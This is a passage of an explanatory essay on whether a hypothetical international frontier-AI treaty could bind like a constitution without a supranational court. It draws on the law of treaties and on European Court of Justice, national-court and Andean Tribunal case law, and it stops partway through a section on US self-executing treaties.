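# Can an international AI agreement gain constitution-like binding force without a supranational court?

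## What it would mean for an AI agreement to bind like a constitution

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Some governments now want one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most treaties bind rather loosely. They cover only the states that joined, extend only as far as their wording, and take effect inside each country only as far as its own law allows. A constitution is much harder to escape because judges apply it directly, it prevails over ordinary statutes, and no province or ministry can withdraw from it.

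The agreements that founded the European Communities, the forerunners of the European Union, began as ordinary treaties in the 1950s. They came to bind much as a constitution does because a court above the member states ruled that they did, and national judges accepted this. No such court exists for AI, and the United States and China seem unlikely to agree to one. The question is whether an AI agreement could gain similar force without one.

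### How a treaty comes to bind

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the basic rules for treaties. An agreement that states concluded in writing under international law is a treaty, even if it is called a "protocol", "covenant" or "accord".

States usually commit themselves to a treaty in stages. Negotiators agree on a text and representatives sign it. Signature can bind a state if the negotiators so agreed, but normally it only obliges the state, under Article 18, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Even this duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. Next comes approval at home, which in the United States takes the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Ratification is a separate step, in which the government then tells the other states that it consents to be bound, typically by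 depositing a document with an agreed keeper. Finally, the treaty has to enter into force. Its text normally sets the condition for this, but if it doesn't, Article 24 requires the consent of every state that took part in the negotiation.

A treaty can take decades to become binding after states sign it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and more than 170 states have ratified it, but it enters into force only after 44 named states ratify it. Several of those, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty is not in force for any state.

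Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, and Article 27 bars them from using national law to justify a failure to perform it. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without that state's consent.

Article 27 governs what one state may say to another, but it does not oblige a judge in Washington or Beijing to set a national statute aside. The judge may well apply the statute, which would put the country in breach of international law even though everyone involved had acted lawfully under domestic law. This gap between international and domestic obligations accounts for much of the difference between a treaty and a constitution.

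### Binding, enforced, obeyed

A rule is binding if states are legally obliged to follow it, enforced if others act against violators, and obeyed if the states do follow it. People often confuse the three, and the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change is a good example of how they differ.

The legal scholar Bodansky (2016) points out that, whether or not the Paris Agreement is binding, it has no enforcement mechanism, and courts in some countries may be unable to hear a case about it. Negotiators still fought over its legal character. The last issue they settled was a drafting error that had turned a non-binding provision into an obligation by using "shall" where the delegations meant "should". A note in the United Nations' legal library classes the agreement as a treaty, but one in which some provisions create no legal duty and countries are not obliged to achieve their own national targets.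 American politics is part of the reason. According to Quartz's *Is the Paris climate agreement legally binding*, binding outcomes would have required President Obama to seek approval from a Senate that his opponents controlled, so the negotiators made the procedures binding instead.

Bodansky, drawing on the philosopher H.L.A. Hart, argues that a legal duty no one enforces still leads people inside the system to see compliance as required rather than optional, a point Quartz also reports. This effect is real, but it does not guarantee compliance. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination rates, notes that human rights treaties carry few penalties and that some governments may ratify them with no intention of complying, to get into an international organisation or to deflect criticism. Conversely, the Basel Committee, a group of central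 banks and bank supervisors, issues capital rules with no legal force, yet regulators in most large economies write them into national law.

The research does not clearly rank the three. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites work by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms are the main design feature negotiators could change to improve this. Bodansky, in *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter*, is more cautious. He thinks nobody can say definitively how much binding form matters, that transparency and precision may matter as much, and that a binding text can backfire if it deters states from joining or leads them to promise less. An AI agreement could therefore be strongly binding in law and still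 fail if a government trained a forbidden model without consequences.

### Five properties

Constitution-like force consists of five properties. Constitutionalisation is the process by which a treaty acquires some or all of them.

1. Direct effect: people can rely on a treaty rule before a national court without a further national law. American lawyers call such a treaty self-executing, and as a blog at Columbia Law School explains, it becomes enforceable law on ratification. A passenger hurt on an international flight can sue in an American court on the Montreal Convention of 1999 itself.
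2. Supremacy, also called primacy: the treaty rule prevails over conflicting national law, including later law. Dutch judges, under the Dutch constitution, may not apply a statute that conflicts with a treaty provision binding on everyone.
3. Growth beyond the text: the parties' duties develop through interpretation, practice or decisions, without a new treaty. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for most Security Council decisions, yet the Council has long treated an abstention as no obstacle.
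4. Reach beyond consent: the rule binds states that never joined, or parties that voted against it. The Vienna Convention is a mild example. The United States signed it and never ratified it, but as the American ocean agency NOAA notes, the country generally accepts it as an authoritative statement of customary international law, the unwritten law that forms when states follow a practice and accept it as law.
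5. Entrenchment: the agreement is hard to leave or to amend. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that it would need the consent of all the other parties.

A treaty can have one of these features without the others. The Montreal Convention has direct effect in American courts, but any party can withdraw on 180 days' notice. Parties cannot withdraw from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but Americans cannot sue under it because the Senate attached a declaration to that effect when it approved ratification in 1992. A treaty can also have direct effect without full supremacy. An American judge will apply a self-executing treaty over conflicting state law, but if a later federal statute contradicts the treaty, the judge will apply the statute.

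Each property also comes in degrees and can vary by country, so the same clause might have direct effect in the Netherlands and none in the United Kingdom. Entrenchment can make a treaty hard for one state to leave, but Article 54 of the Vienna Convention still allows the parties to end it at any time if they all agree.

### What counts as a supranational court

A supranational court is a standing court above the states, with compulsory jurisdiction and rulings that bind them. "Standing" means it exists before any dispute arises, and "compulsory" means a state inside the system cannot refuse to appear as a defendant. The European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both meet this definition.

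An arbitral tribunal does not qualify as a supranational court. The parties to a dispute set it up and usually choose some of its members, and it dissolves after the award. A national court is permanent and has bailiffs to enforce its rulings, but it takes its authority from one state's constitution, so a ruling in Paris on what a treaty means does not bind judges in Tokyo.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is permanent, and its judgments bind the states in a case, but it can hear a dispute only if those states have consented, through a special agreement, a treaty clause or a general declaration made in advance. This makes it less than a full world court, although it is the institution people most often mistake for one. Britain has made a general declaration, with exceptions. The United States withdrew its own in 1985, after Nicaragua used it to sue, and China has none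 in force. The EU could not be a party, since only states can. The Vienna Convention shows how sparingly governments give their consent. Under Article 66, one party acting alone can take a dispute to the ICJ only when it concerns peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override, such as the ban on genocide. Disputes about withdrawal or breach go to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding.

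An AI treaty that sent every dispute under it to the ICJ would be a borderline case. The court would have compulsory jurisdiction for that treaty, so the agreement could fairly be said to have a supranational court, at least for its member states. The World Trade Organization came close to this with its Appellate Body, a standing panel whose rulings the United States and China both accepted in advance. The United States then blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 the panel had too few members to hear an appeal.

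### The quarrel over the word "constitution"

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this should be called constitutional. In *The Constitutionalization of International Law* (2009), Jan Klabbers, Anne Peters and Geir Ulfstein examined how far the international legal order already has the features of a national constitution, and sketched what a fully constitutional one would involve. Peters has made perhaps the most direct case for using constitutional terms. She argues that because governments now take many decisions through international bodies, national constitutions no longer control all the power that people live under, and constitutional principles at the international level have to make up for the loss. She calls this compensatory constitutionalism. On this view, a constitution is whatever organises and limits public power, and a treaty can do part of that.

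Dieter Grimm, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, thinks that calling a treaty a constitution makes the word meaningless. For him, a constitution is what the American and French revolutions invented, an act by which a people founds a public authority and puts all of it under law. Governments make treaties and can change them. In "Does Europe Need a Constitution?" (1995), he argued that even the EU treaties, which had gone further than any others, were not a constitution in this sense, because their authority came from the member states and there was no European people behind them. He describes what others call constitutionalisation as juridification, meaning that there is more law, and stricter law, without a people having founded a public authority.

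The main dispute is whether a constitution is defined by what it does or by where it comes from, but the five-property test can be applied without settling it. The test depends on facts such as whether a judge applied the clause without a statute, whether the clause survived a later statute that contradicted it, and whether states that never signed are under the same duty. Peters and Grimm could agree on all these facts about a treaty and still disagree about whether to call it a constitution.

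Grimm could still fairly object that this test leaves out what he cares about most, the founding people. An agreement could meet all five criteria even if the citizens living under it had never had a say. That is a serious objection to wanting such an agreement, but it doesn't affect whether one is possible, which is the narrower question here.

### The example agreement

An invented treaty makes the question concrete. Its parties are the United States, China, the EU and the United Kingdom, and it has three clauses:

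1. No one may carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP without a licence.
2. Each party admits inspectors to its data centres.
3. Each party reports serious AI incidents to the others within 72 hours.

FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that make up training, and a limit of this kind is called a compute threshold. The figure of 10^26 is stipulated to make the example concrete and does not imply that danger begins there.

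The EU's participation raises a small technical problem, because the Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states. The United Nations' 1986 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations or between International Organizations* has 44 parties and largely repeats the same rules. The United States has ratified neither convention, but the rules apply to it as customary law. The ordinary law of treaties is therefore a reasonable guide to what the example agreement could do on its first day in force, without further steps to strengthen it.

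The treaty could do fairly little if an American company trained a model with three times the permitted computation and no licence. It puts the duty on the United States, so unless an American court found Clause 1 self-executing, the company would have broken no law that a judge could apply. If Congress then passed a statute permitting the run, American judges would follow the statute. The other parties could complain under Article 27, but only to the US government.

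Suppose better algorithms deliver the same dangerous capability with a tenth of the computation. Article 31 lets the parties' agreed practice shape the meaning of a vague phrase such as "serious incident", but a number such as 10^26 leaves little to interpret. The parties could amend the number, but under Article 40 the new number would bind only those that accepted it. Under Article 34, the agreement would not cover a laboratory that moved to a fifth country.

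Since the three clauses do not mention withdrawal, Article 56 forbids it unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then a party must give twelve months' notice. This somewhat entrenches the agreement, but Article 60 weakens that protection in practice. After a material breach by one party, another may suspend the treaty for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position, and a secret frontier training run could plausibly be such a breach. Without a court to rule on whether a breach had occurred, each government would initially judge for itself whether the others had cheated.

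Even this starting point is hypothetical, since no treaty limiting frontier AI is in force. In late November 2026, the UN Secretary-General was still asking states to start discussing a framework, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

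## How the European Court of Justice gave a treaty constitutional force

The Treaty of Rome, which founded the European Economic Community, took effect in 1958 among six states: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Unlike the example agreement, it had a court, in Luxembourg, that no member could refuse to appear before. The United States Constitution has a clause placing it above state law, but the Treaty of Rome had no clause placing it above national law, and its successors still have none. A European constitution signed in 2004 would have included one, but French and Dutch voters rejected it. The Treaty of Lisbon, which replaced it, has only an annexed declaration recalling the Court's case law. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* notes that primacy over national law is a cornerstone of EU law even though the treaty does not include it.

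The judges supplied the rule themselves over about thirty years, often in disputes over quite small sums.

### Van Gend en Loos and direct effect

The case behind the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) began in September 1960, when a Dutch transport company imported ureaformaldehyde, a resin used mostly as glue, from West Germany. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8%. The company said the rate had been 3% when the Treaty of Rome took effect, and Article 12 of the treaty forbade members to raise customs duties on trade among themselves. The customs authorities replied that the resin had already belonged in a 10% category, so the duty had not increased.

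A Dutch tax tribunal, the Tariefcommissie, had to settle this, but it first needed to know whether a company could rely on Article 12, since the article set out obligations only for states. In August 1962 it referred the question to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The Belgian, Dutch and West German governments, half the Community's members, argued that a company could not rely on Article 12 in a national court. Belgium said the question was one of Dutch constitutional law, which only a Dutch court could answer. The Dutch government said the treaty was like any other in this respect, and warned that a contrary ruling might make states less willing to cooperate. The Germans pointed out that a German customs law in breach of Article 12 would still be valid in Germany. Even the Court's advocate general, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they decide, advised that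 the article bound only states.

The judges disagreed with all of them in February 1963. They first considered the treaty as a whole. A common market directly concerns the people who trade in it, and the preamble mentions peoples as well as governments. Article 177 also lets national courts ask the Court of Justice what the treaty means, which suggests that people can invoke the treaty in those courts. The judges concluded that the states had created a "new legal order" whose subjects included their own nationals. Article 12 was a clear and unconditional prohibition that national courts could apply without further legislation, so the company could rely on it.

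The argument from the treaty's mention of peoples is weak, because the UN Charter also opens by mentioning peoples and hardly anyone thinks that individuals can sue on it. The argument from Article 177 is better, although a sceptic could answer that the article would still have been useful in countries like the Netherlands, whose constitution already let judges apply treaties. The Court's practical argument was stronger. It reasoned that individuals protecting their own rights would supervise governments effectively, in addition to the other states and the Commission, the Community's executive. If only the Commission or another government could complain about an illegal duty, the complaint might come too late to help the importer who had paid it.

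It left the Dutch tribunal to work out whether the duty on the resin had actually risen.

### Costa v ENEL and supremacy

Italy nationalised its electricity industry in December 1962 and transferred the companies' assets to a state board, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the companies, disputed an electricity bill in Milan's lowest civil court and argued that the nationalisation law broke four articles of the Treaty of Rome.

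Direct effect alone could not help him. Italian judges gave the treaty the same rank as the ordinary statute that had brought it into Italian law in 1957, so later statutes, including the nationalisation law, overrode it. The Italian Constitutional Court took this view in a parallel case in March 1964. The Italian government therefore told the Court of Justice that the Milan judge's questions were "absolutely inadmissible", because the judge had to apply the Italian statute regardless and had no use for an interpretation of the treaty.

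This objection forced the issue. In the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the judges could accept the questions only by holding that a later national law could not prevail over the treaty, and in July 1964 they did so. They gave several reasons:

- The members had set up a Community of unlimited duration with its own institutions and real powers, and had thereby limited their own sovereign rights.
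- If each state could override the treaty by statute, the same rule would have different force in different countries.
- The treaty has special procedures for states that want permission to depart from it, and these would be pointless if an ordinary law would do.
- Article 189 makes Community regulations binding and "directly applicable" in every member state, which would mean nothing if a state could cancel them alone.

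Much of this reasoning would apply to nearly any treaty. Any agreement is weakened if its parties can pass laws to escape it, and international law already forbids a state to use its own laws to excuse a breach. The Court added that national courts had to enforce this prohibition, and it justified that step mostly by claiming that the Community's treaty was unlike others. The argument is coherent, but other judges could have rejected it without making an obvious mistake.

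Costa won little beyond the principle. The judges found that two of the four treaty articles he relied on gave individuals rights. They held that one of these only required Italy to treat foreigners no worse than Italians, and they left the Milan judge to decide whether the nationalisation broke the other.

### Rights, lower courts and compensation

Supremacy raised a problem in countries whose constitutions protect fundamental rights. Internationale Handelsgesellschaft, a Frankfurt trading company, lost part of the deposit it had paid for a licence to export maize meal because it did not export the full amount in time. The local administrative court thought the Community's deposit rules violated German constitutional rights, including economic liberty. *Lawyers, Judges, and the Making of a Transnational Constitution*, Stein's (1981) history of these cases, quotes the court's view that Community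 primacy "must yield before the principles of the German Basic Law".

In 1970 the Court ruled that not even a national constitution could invalidate a Community rule. But it added that fundamental rights were among the general principles of Community law, and that it would protect them itself, drawing inspiration from the constitutional traditions of the member states. It then upheld the disputed deposit. The treaty had no bill of rights, so this protection was another of the Court's inventions. Weiler (1991), in *The Transformation of Europe*, thinks it was close to indispensable, since German and Italian judges could hardly have accepted a supreme law that might violate the rights in their own constitutions.

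Simmenthal, decided in 1978, settled which judges had to enforce the supremacy of Community law. An Italian firm had imported beef from France and paid a fee for a health inspection at the border. Community law forbade such fees, but a later Italian statute imposed them. The Italian Constitutional Court already accepted that Community law should prevail, but it reserved the power to decide each case, so local judges had to wait for its ruling. The European Court of Justice ruled that every national judge, however junior, must set the conflicting statute aside at once. Italy had warned that this might cause disruption, but Stein found no sign that refund claims had overwhelmed Italian offices afterwards.

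A directive, a type of Community law, sets a result and leaves each government to pass the legislation needed to achieve it, so a government could still avoid its obligations by doing nothing. A 1980 directive required members to guarantee workers' unpaid wages when an employer went bankrupt, and Italy missed the 1983 deadline for passing the law. Andrea Francovich and other unpaid workers sued. The directive was too vague for direct effect, because it let each state choose which body would pay. The Court nevertheless held in 1991 that Italy had to compensate the workers, provided that the directive was meant to give individuals rights, that the content of those rights was clear from its text, and that the state's failure had caused the loss. The treaty did not mention this remedy. Francovich himself eventually lost, because the Court ruled in 1995 that the directive did not cover employers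 in his employer's position.

### How the preliminary reference works

In each of these rulings, the Court answered a question from a national judge rather than giving an order to a government. The judges sent their questions under the preliminary reference procedure in Article 177 (now Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union).

A preliminary reference starts with an ordinary lawsuit in which a private party claims in a national court that a national rule breaches the treaty. The judge can suspend the case and ask the European Court of Justice what the treaty means. Any national court may do this, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must. The parties, the Commission and the member governments can all submit arguments. The Court interprets the treaty, officially without ruling on the national law, and sends its answer back. The national judge then applies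 it to the facts and gives judgment.

In practice, the European Court of Justice's answer often leaves the national judge little to decide. In Costa, the Milan judge had more or less asked whether an Italian law was valid, and the Court claimed the power to extract the proper question of interpretation from a badly framed one.

This last step, in which the answer comes back as a national judgment, made it harder for governments to disobey. The treaty also let the Commission sue a government directly, but Weiler notes that the Commission had political reasons to hold back, too few staff to notice most violations, and no interest in small ones, and that if it won, it got only a declaration with no penalty attached. (Fines became possible in 1993.) A government could ignore such a declaration and lose only some goodwill. To ignore a reference ruling, it had to defy its own courts, for example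 by refusing a refund they had ordered, and do so again when the next importer sued. "A state, in our Western democracies, cannot disobey its own courts," Weiler writes. The limit to Western democracies matters because China, one of the example agreement's four parties, is not one.

By Stein's count, private parties had started 764 cases under Article 177 by mid-1980, while the Commission had brought 106 direct actions against governments. Weiler acknowledges that the system still had gaps. Some violations never gave anyone a reason to sue, governments exploited the delays, and the procedure depended on national judges being willing to refer questions to the Court.

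### Why governments and judges went along

Stein's explanation is the best known. He argued that the Court, sitting in tiny Luxembourg, enjoyed the "benign neglect" of governments and the press while it built a federal structure. This must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Three governments had argued against direct effect before the Court, and Italy had argued against supremacy. They knew what was at stake, and they stayed in the Community after they lost.

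Weiler's answer draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished two ways members respond to an organisation that disappoints them: they can leave (exit) or demand changes from within (voice). Weiler focuses mainly on what he calls selective exit, where a state remains a member but ignores the obligations it dislikes. Direct effect, supremacy and the preliminary reference largely removed this option. Because members could no longer ignore the rules, they had a strong reason to control how the Community made them. France boycotted Community meetings in 1965 over the planned move to majority voting, and the compromise of 1966 gave each government a veto in practice over anything it considered very important. On Weiler's account, governments could accept such binding law because none of it could now pass against their will.

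Weiler doesn't claim that Van Gend en Loos caused the French boycott, and he admits that proof is hard to find. His best evidence is a 1975 report on the terms of membership, in which the British government explained that Community law applied directly in member countries, then immediately reassured readers that each state could block decisions. Majority voting spread again after 1987 and the doctrines survived, so the veto may have helped to establish them without being necessary to keep them. If Weiler is right, the parties to an equally binding AI agreement would probably insist on vetoes over new rules, which would limit how far the agreement could grow beyond its text.

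This explains the governments' behaviour better than the judges'. Weiler thinks national judges found the legal reasoning persuasive, followed respected courts in neighbouring countries, and gained power over their own parliaments. The political scientist Karen Alter, in *Establishing the Supremacy of European Law* (2001), objects that courts compete with each other as well as with politicians. A lower-court judge who disliked a higher court's position could bypass it by asking Luxembourg, whose answer would prevail, and so gain influence at the higher court's expense. The cases fit Alter's account. The questions in Costa, Internationale Handelsgesellschaft and Simmenthal all came from lower courts, while the constitutional courts of Italy and Germany resisted, and later accepted supremacy on their own terms when they could no longer stop the courts below them. Alter also argues that politicians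 cared mainly about the case in front of them, which let the Court establish a far-reaching principle while the government kept the policy it wanted. In Costa, for example, Italy kept its nationalised electricity.

States normally enforce trade treaties by retaliation. If one raises a tariff unlawfully, the other raises one in return. The Treaty of Rome did not clearly forbid this, and Belgium and Luxembourg tried a version of it. When the Commission sued them in 1963 over an illegal charge on imported dairy products, they argued that the Community had failed to meet its own obligations. The Court ruled in November 1964, a few months after *Costa*, that members could not take the law into their own hands, and later judgments held that one state's breach did not excuse the same breach by another. William Phelan argues in *In Place of Inter-State Retaliation* (2015) that direct effect made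 this ban workable because importers and national judges took over enforcement. The same Court has refused to give World Trade Organization law direct effect, and WTO members still retaliate.

Phelan also explains why governments could accept such an arrangement. Members traded similar goods with one another, so opening a market seldom wiped out a whole industry, and generous welfare states supported many of the people who lost out. A frontier AI agreement would lack these protections. A dairy farmer can survive a few years of a neighbouring country's illegal import charge, but a government might fear that a rival's forbidden training run would give it a lead that no later judgment could reverse, so it would be much more reluctant to give up the right to respond in kind.

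### The historians' correction

All these explanations presuppose that the Court announced a constitution and others accepted it. Historians with access to the archives doubt that it was that simple. In *Transforming European Law* (2014), Anne Boerger and Morten Rasmussen describe the constitutional reading as a project that particular people pursued for decades against opposition. Michel Gaudet, who headed the Commission's legal service, urged the Court to adopt it. Associations of European lawyers, which the Commission encouraged, promoted it in journals and at conferences, and academics later turned it into the standard account. According to Boerger and Rasmussen, governments and national courts never fully accepted it.

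The Van Gend en Loos judgment summarises the Commission's 1962 submission, which argued that national courts must apply Community law directly and let it prevail even over later statutes. The Commission had therefore set out both direct effect and supremacy before the Court adopted either. According to Weiler, the advocate general thought the treaty could not have direct effect because it had no principle of supremacy, while the Commission argued that direct effect would make supremacy necessary. The sociologist Vauchez, in *The transnational politics of judicialization*, calls Van Gend en Loos and Costa v ENEL foundational myths, which lawyers have since joined together as though the second followed logically from the first.

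Judges wrote the decisive rulings, but the Commission's lawyers had supplied the argument, companies and their lawyers brought the cases, and professors taught the doctrine to the next generation of national judges. An AI agreement that had a court but lacked these people might produce similar rulings with very little effect.

### Resistance from national courts

The strongest national courts accepted the supremacy of Community law slowly and only with conditions. The German Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the maize deposit in 1974, even though the European Court of Justice had already upheld it. In this decision, known as Solange I, the German court held that it would check Community rules against the German constitution as long as (*solange*) the Community had no catalogue of fundamental rights comparable to the German one. In Solange II, in 1986, it said it would refrain from such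 checks as long as the European Court of Justice generally protected rights to an equivalent standard. Relations between the two courts improved a great deal, but the German court had only suspended its power of review.

In France, the highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused in 1968 to set aside a statute that came after the Treaty of Rome. It changed its position only in 1989, twenty-five years after Costa, when a voter named Nicolo challenged that year's European Parliament elections because French citizens in overseas territories had taken part. The Conseil found no conflict between the electoral law and the treaty, but by checking for one it accepted that it could set aside a later statute. It based this power on the French constitution, which ranks treaties above statutes, and not on the European Court of Justice's theory of a new legal order.

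Resistance to the supremacy of EU law continued after Nicolo, although Weiler wrote soon afterwards that the decision had removed the last of it. In May 2020 the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the PSPP, the European Central Bank's programme of buying government bonds, which the European Court of Justice had upheld in 2018. The German judges found the European court's review so inadequate that its judgment was *ultra vires*, meaning outside the powers that Germany had transferred, and did not bind them. They gave the European Central Bank three months to show that the programme was proportionate, or the German central bank would have to withdraw from it. The European Central Bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases went on. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and dropped them that December, after the German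 government formally affirmed that it recognised the primacy of EU law, and the dispute ended without either court conceding anything.

Poland's challenge went further. In July and October 2021, its Constitutional Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties, as the European Court of Justice interprets them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. The disputed European rulings had let Polish judges examine whether the government had appointed other judges lawfully. The October decision came in response to a request from the prime minister. The Polish government was using a court to free itself from supervision, whereas Germany's judges had acted independently of their government.

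On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that Poland had violated the primacy of EU law and the binding effect of the Court's own rulings (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025). It held that national courts cannot decide the limits of the EU's powers for themselves and must refer any doubts to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. It also found that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent court, because of irregular appointments. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, reads the judgment as ruling out both grounds on which national courts have claimed the last word: national constitutional identity and review of whether the EU has exceeded its powers. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on the second ground in 2020,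 so the judgment contradicts that court too.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal rejected the European Court of Justice's judgment the same day. It said the judgment wrongly assumed that European law has primacy over Polish law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (2025). In May 2026, the Tribunal also refused to obey an order from the European Court of Human Rights to admit four judges whom the Polish president would not swear in (Notes from Poland, 2026).

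Polish politics has started to shift the Tribunal. The party that had appointed most of its judges lost power in 2023, and the new parliamentary majority elected its own judges in 2026. On 30 October one of the Tribunal's judges, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, removed its president, Bogdan Święczkowski, from his duties, and on 26 November a disciplinary panel suspended him for twelve months, according to OKO.press' *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026). Infobae's *Crisis política en Polonia* (2026) describes the case against him as being about his refusal to let the new judges start work. The suspension therefore does not by itself undo the rulings of 2021. The president and the government still disagree about who may sit on the Tribunal.

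EU funding gave the Court of Justice some leverage beyond its legal doctrines. In October 2021 the Court ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day in a related dispute over the disciplining of judges. When Poland didn't pay, the Commission deducted the fines from EU funds due to the country. Few treaty organisations transfer enough money to their members to do this.

### The same doctrines in the Andes

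The Andean Tribunal of Justice is close to a test of whether a court and the right doctrines are enough to give a treaty constitutional force. Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador, Peru and Venezuela agreed to create it in 1979, and it opened in Quito in 1984. They modelled it on the European Court of Justice and gave it the preliminary reference, and it adopted direct effect and supremacy early on.

Laurence Helfer, Karen Alter and Florencia Guerzovich examined the Andean Tribunal's record in *Islands of Effective International Adjudication* (2009). By then the Tribunal had issued more than 1,400 rulings, making it the third most active international court. Over 90% of them concerned intellectual property. In that field the system worked well. Companies brought cases, national judges referred questions to the Tribunal, and officials followed its answers. In other fields, Andean law remained full of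 exceptions, and governments often evaded it.

They trace the difference to the agencies that register patents and trademarks, which the Andean states had set up or strengthened during the economic reforms of the 1990s. These agencies needed clear common rules, defended them against pressure from governments and foreign companies, and used the Tribunal's rulings to guide their daily work. Trade and agriculture had no such agencies, so national judges rarely sent the Tribunal questions about them. *Nature or Nurture?* (2010), a companion article by Alter and Helfer, compares the two courts directly and finds the Andean judges much less inclined to expand the law, largely because they lacked the network of sympathetic judges, lawyers and academics that had supported the European judges.

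A comparison of two regions cannot isolate one cause. The Andean countries also traded relatively little with each other, and several went through severe political crises, so Phelan's conditions were missing as well. But those differences less easily explain the contrast within the Andean system, where the same judges applied the same doctrines in the same countries and succeeded mainly where a domestic institution wanted the rules to work. An AI agreement may well depend on whether each party has a competent licensing agency with a stake in it, whether or not the agreement has a court.

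### What would have to replace the court

In Europe, the Court performed five functions for which an AI agreement without one would need substitutes.

1. Declaring the doctrine. The text did not give the Treaty of Rome force inside national law, so someone with authority had to do it. The parties to the example agreement could write direct effect and supremacy into the treaty themselves, but they would have to do so openly, and the US Senate would have to approve it.
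2. Uniform interpretation. Luxembourg gave every national judge the same answer. Without a common interpreter, American, British, Chinese and European authorities could each decide for themselves whether several linked training runs count as one, and a laboratory could choose the most lenient reading.
3. Neutral settlement. A government accused of a breach could lose before judges who did not work for its rivals. If Washington accused Beijing of an unlicensed run, nobody outside the dispute could at present make a finding that both had to accept.
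4. Access for private parties. Van Gend en Loos sued because it wanted its money back, and it exposed a violation that the Commission might never have pursued. A rival AI company might have a similar motive to challenge an unlicensed run, but it would first have to find out about it, and a training run is much easier to hide than a customs duty.
5. Replacing retaliation. One member's breach did not license the others to copy it. Under the example agreement, each party could answer a suspected violation by suspending the treaty and starting a forbidden run of its own, so a substitute would have to give it a remedy that it trusted more.

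## National courts applying a treaty on their own authority

National judges could do two of those five jobs themselves. If their constitution allows it, they could declare that a treaty has force in national law and hear private parties who want to rely on it. Lawyers call a state monist if a treaty becomes part of its national law on ratification, and dualist if the treaty first needs a statute. Few countries fit either label exactly, and the four parties to the example agreement would each treat it differently.

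### The Netherlands: treaties above statutes

The Dutch constitution gives national courts about as much power to apply treaties as any constitution does. Under Article 93, in the English text in the *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012), treaty provisions whose content can bind everyone become binding once the government publishes them. Article 94 places such provisions above conflicting statutes. Article 120 forbids judges to review acts of parliament against the constitution. A Dutch judge therefore cannot set a statute aside for violating free speech under the Dutch constitution, but can do so under the European Convention on Human Rights. Treaties take precedence even over the constitution, according to *Parliamentary Participation in the Netherlands*.

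A long Dutch dispute about smoking shows how judges decide which treaty provisions "can bind everyone". The Netherlands banned smoking in bars and restaurants in 2008, then exempted small cafés without staff in 2011. An anti-smoking association, Clean Air Nederland, sued the state under Article 8(2) of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires each party to adopt measures against tobacco smoke in indoor public places. The government argued that neither the text nor the drafting history showed any intention to give the clause direct effect.

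The Dutch Supreme Court ruled for the association on 10 October 2014. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Association of CAN v. Netherlands*, it found the obligation precise enough to override the exemption. In a letter to the Senate, the Dutch government (2014) accepted that the exemption had lost its legal force on the day of the ruling. No international court had interpreted the clause for the judges, and the plaintiff was an association rather than a company with money at stake.

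The association then challenged the separate smoking rooms that cafés could still have. In 2016 a court in The Hague held that the same clause had no direct effect, contrary to the 2014 ruling, according to the University of Groningen's *The Hague Court ruling of 14-09-2016*. The appeal court reversed that decision, and in September 2019 the Supreme Court agreed that the rooms violated the treaty. The Dutch Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport told parliament in *Tabaksbeleid* (2019) that the rooms were illegal with immediate effect. So even under a constitution very favorable to treaties, it took two rounds of litigation to settle the effect of one treaty sentence. Winning also didn't bring much enforcement. After the first ruling, inspectors planned no additional checks on cafés, according to DutchNews' *No increase in inspections planned as ban on smoking extended* (2014).

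Judges can also give a treaty priority over national law without a constitutional clause. Belgium had no such clause in 1971, when its highest civil court heard a dispute over charges on imported milk products. According to Craig's *The ECJ, National Courts and the Supremacy of Community Law*, the court held that a treaty with direct effect must prevail over national law because of the nature of international law. On that reasoning, any sufficiently precise treaty could have the same force in Belgium, even if it had no court of its own.

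### The United States: a promise or a rule

American lawyers have understood since *Foster v. Neilson* in 1829 that courts can enforce a treaty provision directly only if it is self-executing, as Bradley (2009) explains in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*. This limit applies even though the US Constitution's Supremacy Clause lists treaties, alongside federal statutes and the Constitution itself, as the "supreme Law of the Land".

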